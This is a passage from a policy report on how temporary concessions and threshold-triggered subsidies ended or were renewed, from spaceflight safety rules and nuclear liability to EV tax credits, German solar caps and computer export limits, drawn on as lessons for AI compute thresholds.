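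Congress sided with the companies but gave them three years instead of eight. A later review by the FAA's rulemaking committee supported the companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026), the committee reported in April 2025 that it saw no "urgent need for a new safety framework" while the industry was so young. It attributed the slow progress on standards to the industry's "minimal growth" and asked the FAA to adopt a new list of indicators. Industry representatives sat on the committee, so its view is less independent than RAND's.

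By November 2026 there was little public sign of a move to extend the ban again. The law firm Akin Gump's *Space Legislation Tracker* (2026), which runs to mid-April, describes no bill as extending the ban. The U.S. House of Representatives' *OUTPACE in Space Act* (2026), a bill introduced that month, would loosen rules on launch and re-entry but would not change the learning period. The White House's *National Space Transportation Policy* (2026), issued in August, does not mention the period. In mid-November the Congressional Research Service still described the choice as open.

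This silence is weak evidence that the ban will end. The last extension was in a defence bill that became law nine days before the ban was due to expire, and Congress will probably pass another defence bill in December 2027. Even if the ban ends, rules will take time. The FAA estimated in 2024 that, without a further extension, they could take effect around April 2028, more than three years after the ban was then due to end. The same delay after the current end date would mean rules in 2031.

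### The ban on Internet access taxes

In October 1998 Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which barred state and local governments from taxing Internet access for three years, and from taxing online commerce more heavily than other commerce. About a quarter of American households were online at the time, and the Act's sponsors feared that thousands of local tax authorities would keep the Internet from spreading. Supporters of a federal ban on state AI laws have cited the Act's preemption of state law as a precedent.

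Congress extended the ban eight times before making it permanent in February 2016. The first three extensions, in 2001, 2004 and 2007, were laws of their own. The other five were in spending laws passed between September 2014 and December 2015. (A count that included every stopgap of a few days would be higher.)

The ban lapsed twice, for about five weeks in the autumn of 2001 and for 13 months from November 2003 to December 2004. Neither lapse led to a rush of new access taxes, probably because state legislators expected Congress to restore the ban, as it did retroactively in 2004.

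Congress also broadened the ban. The original definition of Internet access left out telecommunications services, so a state might be able to tax a broadband connection over a telephone line but not one over a television cable. In 2004 Congress extended the ban to telecommunications used to provide access. In 2007 it revised the definition to include services such as email and instant messaging that came with a connection, but made clear that states could still tax Internet telephone calls and television. Like revising a threshold, these changes altered what the exemption covered. Some were sensible, since there is little reason to tax one kind of broadband and not another.

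Telephone, cable and Internet companies asked for the renewals, and associations of governors, state legislators and local officials opposed them. Theories of lobbying suggest that a concession is vulnerable when those who lose from it are organised, as they were here. The states won some short renewals and an exception for existing taxes, but they never ended the ban.

No one regularly reviewed whether the Internet still needed protection. The 1998 law did create a commission to study online taxation, and in 2000 a majority of its members favoured a permanent ban on access taxes, but not the two-thirds needed for a formal recommendation. By 2015 about three-quarters of households had an Internet subscription, so the industry was hard to describe as an infant, and supporters of the exemption talked more about keeping access affordable.

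The evidence on the original worry, that taxes would hold back the Internet, was mixed. In 2004, the economists Donald Bruce, John Deskins and William Fox found no sign that people in states with access taxes used the Internet less. The economist Austan Goolsbee argued in 2006 that taxing broadband early could do more damage than ordinary estimates suggest, because it could delay the service in places where it was barely profitable to offer. His argument supports a temporary ban on such taxes better than a permanent one, since the risk of delay no longer applies once the networks exist.

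The exception for states that had taxed internet access before October 1998 did end on time. Congress had kept renewing it along with the ban, but the 2016 law set a final date of 30 June 2020. Texas and the few other states still using the exception were collecting hundreds of millions of dollars a year between them when it ended. The law had given them four years to prepare and required no further decision, much like the phase-out of airline controls. A 2018 Supreme Court ruling also softened the loss by making it easier for states to collect sales tax from online retailers.

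### The cap on nuclear liability

The defence law that extended the ban on passenger safety rules for spaceflight also extended the government's promise to cover some of the damage a launch might do to other people. Launch companies insure themselves up to an amount the FAA sets, and the government would pay claims above that amount, up to a much higher limit, according to SpaceNews. Nuclear power has had a similar arrangement since 1957.

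Insurers in the 1950s had no experience of reactor accidents and would cover only $60 million per plant. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion of property damage, and reactor manufacturers would not go ahead without protection. The Price-Anderson Act added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at $560 million, so victims could recover no more than that from anyone unless Congress acted again. The act was to apply to reactors licensed over the next ten years, by which time its sponsors expected insurers to know enough to design adequate cover of their own.

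Congress renewed the Price-Anderson Act in 1965, 1975 and 1988, each time through a standalone law and for 10 to 15 years. A spending law in February 2003 added less than a year, and a broad energy law in 2005 extended the act to the end of 2025. In March 2024, another spending law extended it by 40 years, to 31 December 2065.

The act lapsed for about a year in 1987–88 and twice between 2002 and 2005, with little effect. A reactor licensed while the act is in force keeps its coverage for life, so expiry affects only reactors licensed afterwards, and almost nobody was planning new ones during those years. The end date therefore put pressure on the industry mainly when it wanted to build new reactors.

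The government's $500 million share ended when the industry reached a measured threshold. Under the 1975 law, every reactor operator had to pay up to $5 million towards an accident at any plant, and the government's share shrank as this pool grew. When the 80th reactor received its licence in 1982, the pool reached $400 million. Private insurance had grown to $160 million, so the two covered the full $560 million and the government's share for commercial reactors fell to zero. Anyone could count the reactors, so no official had to declare the industry mature. The industry also had little reason to oppose the change, because operators would owe the $5 million only after a serious accident.

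The cap on liability survived, but it has risen. In 1988 Congress raised each operator's possible contribution to $63 million per reactor, and the figure is now more than $150 million. Insurance and contributions together now total about $16 billion.

Utilities and reactor manufacturers asked for the renewals. In 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney said that nobody would invest in new nuclear plants without renewal. Unlike the Internet tax ban, the act had formal reviews. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, had to report before the end dates on whether the act was still needed, and recommended renewal in 1998 and 2021. The Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power and whose contractors the act also protects, agreed.

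In one sense the original reason for the concession still holds, because insurers now offer $500 million per site, which after inflation is less than the $60 million they offered in 1957. But the cap gives operators no reason to buy more insurance, so the concession, like the tinplate tariff, affects the measure of whether the industry still needs it. Insurers' inexperience may not have been the main obstacle, since few could afford to cover a disaster on the scale of Fukushima however well they understood the risk.

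### Renewal through must-pass bills

Congress has to pass certain bills every year or so to keep the government open, pay the armed forces or run air traffic control. It has used such bills for all three concessions.

| | Spaceflight | Internet access taxes | Nuclear liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First term | 8 years from 2004 | 3 years from 1998 | 10 years from 1957 |
| Present end date | 1 January 2028 | None | 31 December 2065 |
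| Who asked for renewal | Spacecraft companies | Telephone, cable and Internet companies | Utilities and reactor makers |
| Reviewers' advice | RAND: let it end; industry committee: no urgent need for change | No regular review | Regulator: renew |
| Renewals in unrelated or much broader bills | Seven of eight, counting aviation bills | Five of eight, then the permanent ban | 2003, 2005 and 2024 |

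The law that made the Internet tax ban permanent was mainly about customs enforcement. Some senators had wanted to pair the ban with a bill letting states collect sales tax from online retailers, but they stopped insisting on this after the Senate's leader promised a separate vote on the sales tax bill.

A sunset clause normally gives a concession's opponents an advantage, but putting an extension in a must-pass bill reverses it. In December 2024, a senator who agreed with the FAA that the ban on safety rules for space passengers should end had to get the extension removed from a 1,813-page defence bill or vote against the whole bill. Few senators would vote against a defence bill over the safety of a small number of space tourists.

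Such bills also tend to omit the terms that make a renewal useful, such as reporting requirements. The 2015 space law required a series of reports and an independent assessment. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 defence law required no new reports and no updates to the old ones.

Most of these renewals would probably have had majority support even without the must-pass bills that carried them. Those bills mainly spared Congress from having to defend the renewals. The House passed a permanent Internet tax ban as a standalone bill by voice vote in 2014 and again in 2015, and the longest spaceflight extension was in a law about space.

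### Were the renewals good policy?

The spaceflight extensions have done little visible harm. No paying passenger has died on an American commercial spaceflight, the passengers are few and choose the risk, and the FAA can act after an accident. The FAA issued no new rules after the 2014 crash, and the official investigators did not recommend any. Detailed rules written in 2012 would arguably have suited craft that no longer fly.

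The 2024 extension is harder to defend, because even if the ban had ended, the industry would have had several years before any rule applied. Companies might reasonably doubt that the FAA would keep its rules as flexible as it promised, but they could have contested the rules once the FAA published a draft. The delay also makes it more likely that the first rules will follow a fatal accident, when Congress and the FAA would be in a hurry.

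Congress made the Internet tax ban permanent in 2016, when the argument for helping a young industry no longer applied. The ban may still be good tax policy, but its supporters would have to justify it as a permanent one. It spares households a tax on something they now need for work and school. However, it also costs states money they must raise elsewhere, and a mature industry has no obvious claim to an exemption that electricity and telephone companies often lack.

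The Price-Anderson Act has the best case for renewal. Without it, an operator facing billions of dollars in claims could go bankrupt and leave victims with much less than the $16 billion now available. Congress also used several renewals to make the industry pay more, which Baugus and Bose would call renewal with significant changes. The liability cap is still a subsidy, though economists disagree widely about its size. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it was worth about $22 million a year per reactor under the 1988 terms. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes later corrected the method and got about $2.3 million.

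The 40-year extension of 2024 fits this defence less well. It raised the cover for accidents abroad but left the terms for American plants almost unchanged. Congress can still amend the act at any time, but the industry will not need another renewal until 2065, so Congress has given up the deadline that had helped it get better terms.

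## Subsidies that end at a measured quantity

The American government's share of nuclear liability cover ended with the 80th reactor licence. Governments have also tied the end of a subsidy to a count of cars, an amount of solar capacity or a level of national income. Under these later thresholds, beneficiaries lost the subsidy once they had grown, whereas the tinplate clause of 1890 let an industry keep its tariff if it grew fast enough.

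### The 200,000-car cap

In 2008 Congress created a tax credit of up to $7,500 for Americans who bought plug-in electric cars. Each manufacturer's 200,000th qualifying sale in the United States triggered a phase-out for that manufacturer's cars. Buyers still received the full credit for the rest of that calendar quarter and all of the next. The credit then fell to 50 per cent for six months and 25 per cent for another six before ending. There was no limit on how many cars could earn the credit during the phase-out.

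Tesla reached 200,000 sales in July 2018 and General Motors did so that November, according to *Roadblock or Accelerator?* (Lohawala, 2023), a study of how such subsidies end. The table shows the largest credit available to each company's buyers.

| Quarter | Tesla | General Motors |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2018 | $7,500 (200,000th sale) | $7,500 |
| October–December 2018 | $7,500 | $7,500 (200,000th sale) |
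| January–March 2019 | $3,750 | $7,500 |
| April–June 2019 | $3,750 | $3,750 |
| July–September 2019 | $1,875 | $3,750 |
| October–December 2019 | $1,875 | $1,875 |
| January–March 2020 | $0 | $1,875 |
| From April 2020 | $0 | $0 |

These dates come from two notices by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. *Phase-out of Credit for New Qualified Plug-in Electric Drive Motor Vehicles* (IRS, 2018) explains that the count was based on quarterly sales reports that Tesla had to submit. The General Motors notice (IRS, 2019) relied on the same kind of report. The agency had no discretion over the result, so the trigger was very close to self-executing. The companies held the data, but a large false report would have been risky because states keep their own registration records.

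Congress copied the design from a 2005 credit for ordinary hybrids, which was capped at 60,000 cars per maker. Lohawala notes an allegation that legislators chose that cap to stop Toyota and Honda from gaining more than American firms. However, the first two companies to lose the electric-car credit were American.

### Did Tesla delay its 200,000th sale?

Because the countdown moved in whole quarters, a company gained three months by making the sale that crossed the threshold on 1 July instead of 30 June. If Tesla had crossed in June 2018, its buyers would have received $3,750 less per car in the last quarter of that year, and $1,875 less in the second and fourth quarters of 2019. For a company selling 50,000 cars every quarter, the difference would total $375 million.

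The Christian Science Monitor's *How Tesla could keep some tax incentives for the Model 3* anticipated this two years ahead, in 2016. It described how Tesla might send cars abroad until a new quarter began, then deliver as many as possible at home. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had recently tweeted that the company would put "customer happiness" first, even if that meant a weak quarter for revenue.

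The figures for spring 2018 fit that plan. Tesla (2018) reported building 53,339 cars between April and June but delivering only 40,740, with 15,058 on their way to customers at the end of June. The company had also sent more cars to Canada. The analyst Gene Munster suspected an effort to "game the tax credit", according to Fortune's *Tesla Buyers Hear Clock Ticking as $7,500 Credit Phases Out* (2018). Musk denied any intentional slowdown, though he said Tesla had not paid extra to rush deliveries before the quarter ended.

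There are innocent explanations for most of this. Tesla said production had surged at the end of the quarter, and the cars in transit were only about two weeks' output at the last week's pace of 6,944 cars. Green Car Reports suggested that the Canadian deliveries might have been meant to delay reaching the American threshold, but noted that Ontario was also about to elect a government that had promised to cut the province's generous rebate. In its next letter to shareholders, Tesla (2018) attributed a $579 million rise in its stock of finished cars to "the timing of deliveries", which is consistent with either a deliberate delay or an innocent explanation.

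A company that ignored the calendar would have about a one-in-three chance of crossing the threshold in the first month of a quarter, so Tesla's crossing in July is weak evidence that it timed its sales. Tesla probably knew where the threshold was and at least saw no reason to hurry towards it, but there is no proof that it deliberately held cars back. General Motors evidently didn't time its sales this way, or tried and failed, because it crossed in November and would have gained another quarter of subsidy by waiting until January.

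### Why a quota rewards waiting

Lohawala's simplest model shows why a subsidy with a quantity cap affects a firm differently from one with a deadline. A single manufacturer sells cars in two periods. Under a deadline, only first-period buyers get the subsidy, while under a cap, second-period buyers also get it if first-period sales stayed below the cap.

With her numbers, the firm sells 90 cars in the first period under a deadline. A subsidy of 10 per car reproduces that figure, and the firm then earns 675 in the first period and 75 in the second, for a total of 750. Under a quota of 50 cars, the firm instead stops just short of the quota, because it then earns about 540 in the first period, keeps the subsidy, and earns 675 in the second, for a total of about 1,215.

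A firm has less incentive to restrict sales to protect its subsidy if early sales lead to later ones. More electric cars on the road attract more charging stations, and buyers learn about the cars from their neighbours. A firm that restricts sales loses some of this growth, so theory alone can't determine whether it will do so.

Lohawala used registrations from 30 states between 2011 and 2017 to simulate how carmakers would have set prices in 2017 and 2018 under each design. In the simulation, each million dollars of public money led to 75 additional electric car sales with one deadline for the whole market, 78 with a separate deadline for each carmaker, and 64 with a binding quota. The quota was the most profitable design for carmakers.

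The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Firms in the model can restrict sales only by raising prices, so the quota adds $13,500 to the price of a Tesla Model S, an increase Lohawala herself finds unconvincing. The simulated quota is also harsher than the real one. In the model, a firm that reaches the limit loses the subsidy in the next period, whereas the law gave Tesla nearly six months of unlimited full credits afterwards. That gave a company a reason to time when it reached the limit and then sell as fast as it could.

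Buyers also rushed to get the credit before it shrank. Tesla (2019) reported that deliveries of its two expensive models fell to 12,100 in early 2019, from about 25,000 a quarter, partly because Americans had bought before the first cut. *Cap or No Cap?* (2022), which studied the loss of the credit for cars including General Motors' Chevrolet Volt, found no large swing in sales beforehand. But it looked at growth from 2017 to 2018, and Volt buyers could get the full credit until the end of March 2019, so its comparison would miss a rush in the first three months of 2019.

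### The cap goes and the credit follows

Tesla, General Motors and Nissan argued that the cap punished them for starting early, since newer rivals could still offer buyers the credit. In 2017 they joined a coalition to remove the cap, but it survived that year's tax reform. According to Lohawala, the leading makers then began to favour abolishing the credit for everyone. Abolition would benefit a firm that had used up its credits, because its competitors would lose theirs.

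AFPM (2019), the trade association of American oil refiners, modelled the cost of later proposals to raise the cap to 500,000 or 600,000 cars or remove it. Refiners sell the fuel that electric cars replace, so any extension had at least one organised opponent.

Toyota reached the cap of 200,000 cars in spring 2022. In June its American head and the heads of General Motors, Ford and Stellantis asked Congress to lift the cap and suggested an end date set for when the market was more mature. In August Congress replaced the cap with a single deadline at the end of 2032, so buyers of Teslas and Chevrolets could claim the credit again from January 2023. It also added conditions, including North American assembly and limits on the car's price and the buyer's income.

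The new promise lasted less than three years. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have ended the credit for most cars that December and kept it for another year only for makers that had sold fewer than 200,000 qualifying cars (Michigan Public, 2025). Most large makers had already passed this revived threshold. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2025), an advocacy group that supports electric cars, found that probably only one Honda and its Acura sister model would still qualify. The Senate preferred one end date for all makers, and the final law denied the credit for any car acquired after 30 September 2025.

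That date had the opposite effect on sales from the cap. Tesla's finance chief said the company postponed its cheaper models to build and deliver "as many vehicles as possible" before the credit expired, S&P Global reported. The rush for the credit gave Tesla a record quarter, according to Fortune (2025). Buyers could secure the credit before their car arrived, because a binding written contract and a payment of any size counted as acquiring the car, according to the IRS's *FAQs for modification of sections 25C, 25D, 25E, 30C, 30D, 45L, 45W* (2025).

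The full history is therefore "ended on time" for Tesla and General Motors, then revived with a new end date, then "ended early".

### Germany's 52 gigawatts

Germany's renewable energy law guarantees owners of new solar installations a price for their electricity, normally for 20 years. In 2012 politicians agreed, as a compromise, that support for new installations would be "reduced to zero" once total solar capacity exceeded 52 gigawatts (translation by Grüner Strom Label, which certifies green electricity). Existing owners would keep their guaranteed price. By 2020 the cap mainly affected installations of up to 750 kilowatts, such as those on houses, barns and warehouses, because larger ones competed for support in separate auctions.

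The count was public and fairly precise. A Green party bill published by the Bundestag, the German parliament, put capacity at 48 gigawatts at the end of June 2019. Grüner Strom Label cites 47 gigawatts, from the Federal Network Agency, the country's energy regulator. The difference equalled three or four months of new installations at the time, but both figures were close to the limit.

The solar industry led the campaign for repeal of the cap. Its association, the BSW, took the matter as far as the constitutional court (Wolfenstein, 2020, *Solardeckel-Fall sichert einem Drittel der Solarunternehmen die Existenz*). The Greens warned that the market for smaller installations could collapse, because their owners were poorly placed to sell electricity without a guaranteed price. The BSW's head argued in a statement to the energy committee that the cap dated from a time of technical limits and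 supposed financial ones, and now contradicted the government's own climate goals (Bundestag, 2020).

By then almost nobody defended the cap openly. The government had announced in its 2019 climate programme that it would remove the cap. But according to Xpert.Digital, a trade blog, the conservative parties in the coalition, the CDU and its Bavarian ally the CSU, refused to approve repeal until they got an agreement on how far wind turbines must stand from houses. Staffler (2020), a CSU member of parliament, said, however, that her party had fought for repeal in weeks of talks, including with the CDU. The eventual compromise let each state set its own distance rule for wind turbines.

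Parliament then repealed the cap on 18 June 2020 through a law on energy use in buildings, and the chamber of state governments approved the law on 3 July. Solar capacity was 51 gigawatts, and S&P Global's *Germany scraps 52 GW solar cap, avoids onshore wind distance rule* (2020) reported that the cap would otherwise have applied later that summer.

The committee votes are a poor guide to what each party wanted. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft und Energie* (2020) records that the Greens voted against the buildings law, which included the repeal. The governing parties voted against the Greens' separate bill, whose only purpose was the same repeal. Congress likewise renewed the American exemptions in defence and spending bills, which makes it hard to tell from the votes who supported them.

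Repeal was easier to justify here than in most of the cases so far. The cap limited costs and did not measure whether solar firms could manage without help, and new systems had become cheaper to support. The guaranteed price for a small new rooftop system had fallen from 19.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in April 2012 to about 9 cents in summer 2020. Germany also needed roughly twice as much solar capacity by 2030 to meet its targets. Households still paid for the support through a surcharge on their electricity, but they were too scattered to organise against it.

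The law's automatic cuts to the guaranteed price for new installations remained in force after the repeal. The price fell faster when people installed more panels. This resembles the quota that Melitz recommended, whose protection shrinks without further decisions. The industry had little reason to campaign against each small cut, whereas the cap threatened every installer at once.

### India and the $1,000 line

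World Trade Organization rules ban subsidies that a company can receive only if it exports. When the rules took effect on 1 January 1995, they gave most developing countries eight years to comply. The least developed countries and about 20 other poor countries, including India, had no deadline. Each of those 20 or so countries would come under the rules for other developing countries when its income per head reached $1,000 a year.

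WTO members revised this threshold in November 2001, long before India reached it. Their ministers agreed that income would have to stay at or above $1,000, measured in 1990 dollars, for three years in a row. India's income passed $1,000 in unadjusted dollars by about 2009. The WTO's secretariat reported in 2017, using World Bank data, that India had stayed at or above the revised threshold in 2013, 2014 and 2015. The change was reasonable, since inflation would otherwise have raised countries above the threshold without making them richer, but it also postponed the end of India's exemption by several years.

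In March 2018 the United States began a WTO dispute (DS541) over five groups of Indian export programmes, including duty exemptions and special economic zones. It valued the programmes at more than $7 billion a year. Both sides agreed that India had crossed the threshold, but they disagreed about the consequences.

The United States argued that the ban applied as soon as a country crossed the line, because that country then joined the other developing countries, whose eight-year adjustment period had run from 1995 to the end of 2002. India replied that its own eight years should start when it crossed, since otherwise a poor country would get no time to adjust while richer developing countries had received eight years. India also argued that several of its programmes were ordinary refunds of duties, not export subsidies.

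The panel, three trade experts who judged the dispute, circulated its report in October 2019. It accepted the American reading because, under the treaty, the eight years ran "from the date of entry into force of the WTO Agreement", which was the same day for every member. It cleared some of the duty exemptions but found most of the programmes prohibited, and recommended that India withdraw the prohibited ones within 90 to 180 days of the report's adoption.

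India's argument about fairness is stronger than its argument about the text, because a government can't know exactly when its economy will pass an income level, and a rule with no transition period forces it to end its subsidies abruptly. Still, a country near the threshold can see it approaching and prepare, and India had already had far longer than eight years.

The report never took effect, because WTO rules do not allow members to adopt a report while an appeal is pending. India appealed in November 2019, and in December the WTO's Appellate Body fell below the three members it needed to hear cases, because the United States had blocked new appointments. In 2021 India replaced the largest disputed programme with a tax refund that it considered lawful, and kept others. In June 2023 India and the United States agreed to end six disputes, including this one. The American announcement listed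 Indian tariff cuts on goods such as apples and almonds, but no promise to end the remaining export programmes.

India's eight years would have ended in 2023 if they had run from 2015. India lost the case but still got about as much time as it had asked for. The textile quotas had ended on time in 2005 partly because exporting countries could bring a WTO case against any country that kept its quotas past the deadline. That threat is much weaker when the losing country can appeal to a body that has no judges to hear the case.

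### How the numbers performed

| | American car credit | German solar support | WTO export subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Each maker's qualifying sales | Solar capacity nationwide | Income per head in 1990 dollars |
| Who held the data | The makers, which reported to the IRS | The energy regulator | The World Bank and the WTO's secretariat |
| Self-executing? | Yes | Yes, until the repeal | On paper, but enforcement needed a dispute |
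| When lawmakers changed the rule | Four years after Tesla crossed | Shortly before the expected crossing | Over a decade before India crossed |

Nobody seriously disputed any of the three measurements. This is an advantage over the spaceflight indicators, which had no pass mark, but in India's case the dispute shifted to the next clause of the treaty. Drafters have to specify what happens after a threshold is crossed as carefully as the threshold itself.

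Beneficiaries could influence when a threshold was reached only if it applied to a single firm. Tesla could delay reaching its threshold by sending cars to Canada instead of selling them in the United States, but no German installer could keep the country's solar capacity below 52 gigawatts, and no Indian exporter could hold down India's national income. An AI developer is closer to Tesla's position because it decides how much computing to use for a model.

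A per-firm threshold does have the advantage of dividing the industry. When Tesla and General Motors lost the credit, their rivals still had it and had little reason to help them. Congress acted only after Toyota had crossed the threshold and Ford was getting close. The German cap would have hit every installer at once, and the installers campaigned together. Norway had a similar experience, according to Lohawala. In 2012 it planned to withdraw its incentives for electric cars after 2018 or once 50,000 were on the road. It reached 50,000 early in 2015 and kept the incentives anyway.

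Politics could also explain the difference. Legislators in all three countries had come to want more of what they had once promised to stop subsidising. The Congress that lifted the American cap in 2022 wanted a large climate law, and ending support early would have made it harder for the German and Norwegian governments to reach their climate targets.

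## Export limits on computers, encryption and AI chips

The closest past parallel to a compute threshold for AI is the US limit on exports of powerful computers. American companies could sell computers below a set speed almost anywhere, but they needed an export licence (a government permit) to ship faster ones to certain countries. Presidents changed the limit seven times between 1993 and January 2002, raising it almost a thousandfold in total.

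Export controls on computers and AI laws both use a count of operations as a proxy for danger, and that count grows so quickly that a fixed limit soon covers ordinary products. AI laws count the total operations used to train a model, whereas export officials counted the operations a machine could perform each second and restricted only foreign sales. If nobody raised the export limit, it would gradually cover more machines, so controls tightened by default and the industry had to ask for each increase.

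### One number for a whole machine

Officials rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. They calculated the rating from a machine's design, mainly the number and speed of its processors, without running any program on it. A 733-megahertz Pentium III processor rated 1,710 MTOPS in 1999, and a computer with two of them rated 3,177.

This worked reasonably well while a supercomputer was a single rare machine, nearly always American, but badly once engineers learned to link many cheap computers into a cluster that works on one problem. Each computer could be far below the limit while the cluster was far above it. The formula also gave misleading results for new processor designs.

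From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Tier 2 covered much of Latin America, Africa, Asia and Central Europe. Officials feared that computers sold to the 50 countries in tier 3, including China, Russia, India and Israel, would end up in weapons programmes. The government essentially banned sales to tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea. The table gives the speed, in MTOPS, of the fastest computer that a company could export without a licence.

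| Announced | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 3, military buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | No limit | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | No limit | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The separate limits for civilian and military buyers depended on sellers knowing who their customers were. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*). After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move the computers to a commercial computing centre.

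In November 1997 Congress made the limits harder to raise. Before raising them, the President had to report on whether other countries already supplied such computers, on all their potential military uses, and on how those uses would affect American security. The President did not need Congress's approval for the increase.

### What the auditors found

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, checked the President's reports. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), the first report acknowledged that computers at every performance level had significant military uses. The executive branch wanted to raise the limits anyway because computers in this range were so "widely available" that they were "uncontrollable". GAO found that no law or regulation defined either term and that officials had not explained how they applied them.

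This turned the threshold from a proxy for what a foreign army could do with a computer into an estimate of which computers the government could still keep from foreign armies. A study sponsored by the Defense and Commerce Departments gave examples of military tasks and the speeds of the computers used for them, from designing strike aircraft (4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS) to modelling blasts on underground structures (20,000 to 22,000 MTOPS). By August 2000, the tier 3 limit was higher than the computer speeds in every example that GAO listed.

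The civilian limit of 12,300 MTOPS matched the expected speed of a server with eight Intel processors, due in mid-2000. The Defense Department said companies would make millions of servers with four and eight processors. But the department had used an industry forecast that sales in 2000 would be about 550,000 servers with four processors and fewer than 200,000 with eight. Customers who wanted to add processors had to go back to the manufacturer, so manufacturers kept some control.

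The President's report discussed the economic importance of the computer industry but did not assess the effect on national security. The Defense and Commerce Departments defended this by saying that the armed forces relied on American computer makers, which needed foreign sales to stay ahead. GAO replied that this did not answer the question in the law. It also noted that only about 6 per cent of American exports of high-performance computers had gone to tiers 3 and 4 in 1996 and most of 1997.

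A year later, the auditors accepted much of the industry's technical argument. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, while the limit for a single machine was 28,000. Government experts and industry representatives agreed that MTOPS was outdated. Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security". GAO recommended that a panel of experts review the whole system. The Commerce and Defense Departments said they were already reviewing it, but produced no documents when GAO asked.

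The next large increase began in August 2001, when the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an industry group, sent a letter asking for a higher limit. That December the President told Congress that ten companies would make servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors widely available by early 2002. Such a server came close to 190,000 MTOPS, which became the new limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that when auditors contacted the companies, only Unisys was making one, and some of the others had no plans to. Commerce officials had not studied foreign supply because, they said, the industry had made its case informally.

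The industry had lost few sales to the countries concerned because of the old limit. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and approved all but one. The limit may have discouraged some companies from applying, but Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such computers to China, Russia or India that year.

### Which parts of the dispute were factual

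The State Department admitted that the 2001 report had gaps but argued that its main finding was right because countries could cluster cheaper computers. The Commerce Department said its review was thorough and covered both clustering and the worldwide supply of processors. GAO cited an October 2001 analysis in which the Defense Department had concluded that a cluster was not comparable to a single powerful machine.

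The executive branch was wrong about whether ten companies made a certain server, which was a simple question of fact. Whether a cluster can replace a supercomputer is also a factual question, but the answer depends on the task. Clusters do well on problems that split into independent pieces, and less well when the pieces must constantly exchange results. GAO stressed the power of clusters in 2000 and their drawbacks in 2002. Both points were true, but officials could fairly complain that GAO had criticised them first for ignoring clusters and then for relying on them.

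The Commerce Department told GAO in 1999 that the two undefined terms required judgement, and it was right. No audit could have settled how common a product must be before controlling it is pointless, or how much military risk is worth accepting to keep the industry healthy. But because officials refused to define the terms, no one could show that a given computer was still controllable.

The executive branch was right that the 1996 limits could not last. McLoughlin and Fergusson put new desktop computers at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS in 2004, so the original civilian limit would have covered many office machines. This justifies raising the limit, but not by as much as presidents did. Officials matched the limit to a server with eight processors in 1999 and to one with 32 in 2002, so they were allowing for four times as many processors as well as faster ones.

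Congress did little about the inadequate reports. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 to keep the 1997 law's requirements, but Congress did not act on GAO's suggestion that it require the executive branch to comply before changing the limit again. GAO later found that the President's February 2006 report was also incomplete.

That report concerned "adjusted peak performance", the measure that the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, had adopted in December 2005 to replace MTOPS. It is the number of calculations on long (64-bit) numbers that a computer can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by 0.3 for ordinary processors and 0.9 for the vector processors of specialised supercomputers. The United States adopted the measure in 2006 and set the limit at 0.75.

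The change of units hid another large increase in the limit, from 190,000 in the old units to 0.75 in the new ones. An early Itanium chip could perform about 3.2 billion of these calculations per second, so the server with 32 of them that had defined the old limit would have scored about 0.03 in the new units. By this rough calculation, the new limit was more than 20 times looser.

### The two-year permission for 56-bit encryption

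In 1996 the Clinton administration tried a concession with an end date. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys. American companies could easily export products with 40-bit keys, but customers wanted 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many possible values. The administration feared that strong encryption would stop the police and intelligence agencies from reading messages, so it wanted companies to adopt key recovery, in which a third party can supply the key to officials with legal authority to get it.

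That October, the administration offered to let companies export 56-bit products without key recovery for two years from January 1997 if they committed to developing products that included it. Each permission lasted six months, and a company had to meet the milestones in its own plan to renew it. After the two years, companies would be able to export new 56-bit products only if they included key recovery.

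Dozens of companies filed plans, but few foreign customers wanted a product that American officials might be able to unlock. In 1997, 11 prominent cryptographers warned that key recovery on this scale would be expensive and create new security weaknesses. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, cracked a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

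In September 1998, with about three months left, the administration dropped the condition and announced that companies could keep exporting 56-bit products after a single technical review, without plans for key recovery. In January 2000 it removed the limit on key length for most commercial sales. The outcome was therefore "made permanent", and the companies no longer had to do what they had promised in return.

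The bargain was better designed than most concessions in earlier sections, with a fixed end date, written commitments and a check every six months. But the checks covered only whether each company was following its plan, not whether key recovery was a good idea or whether anyone would buy it. By late 1998, enforcing the deadline would have taken American products off the market while foreign companies kept selling stronger ones. Dropping the condition was probably the right decision, though it also taught companies that they could wait out such a condition.

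### AI chips just below the limit

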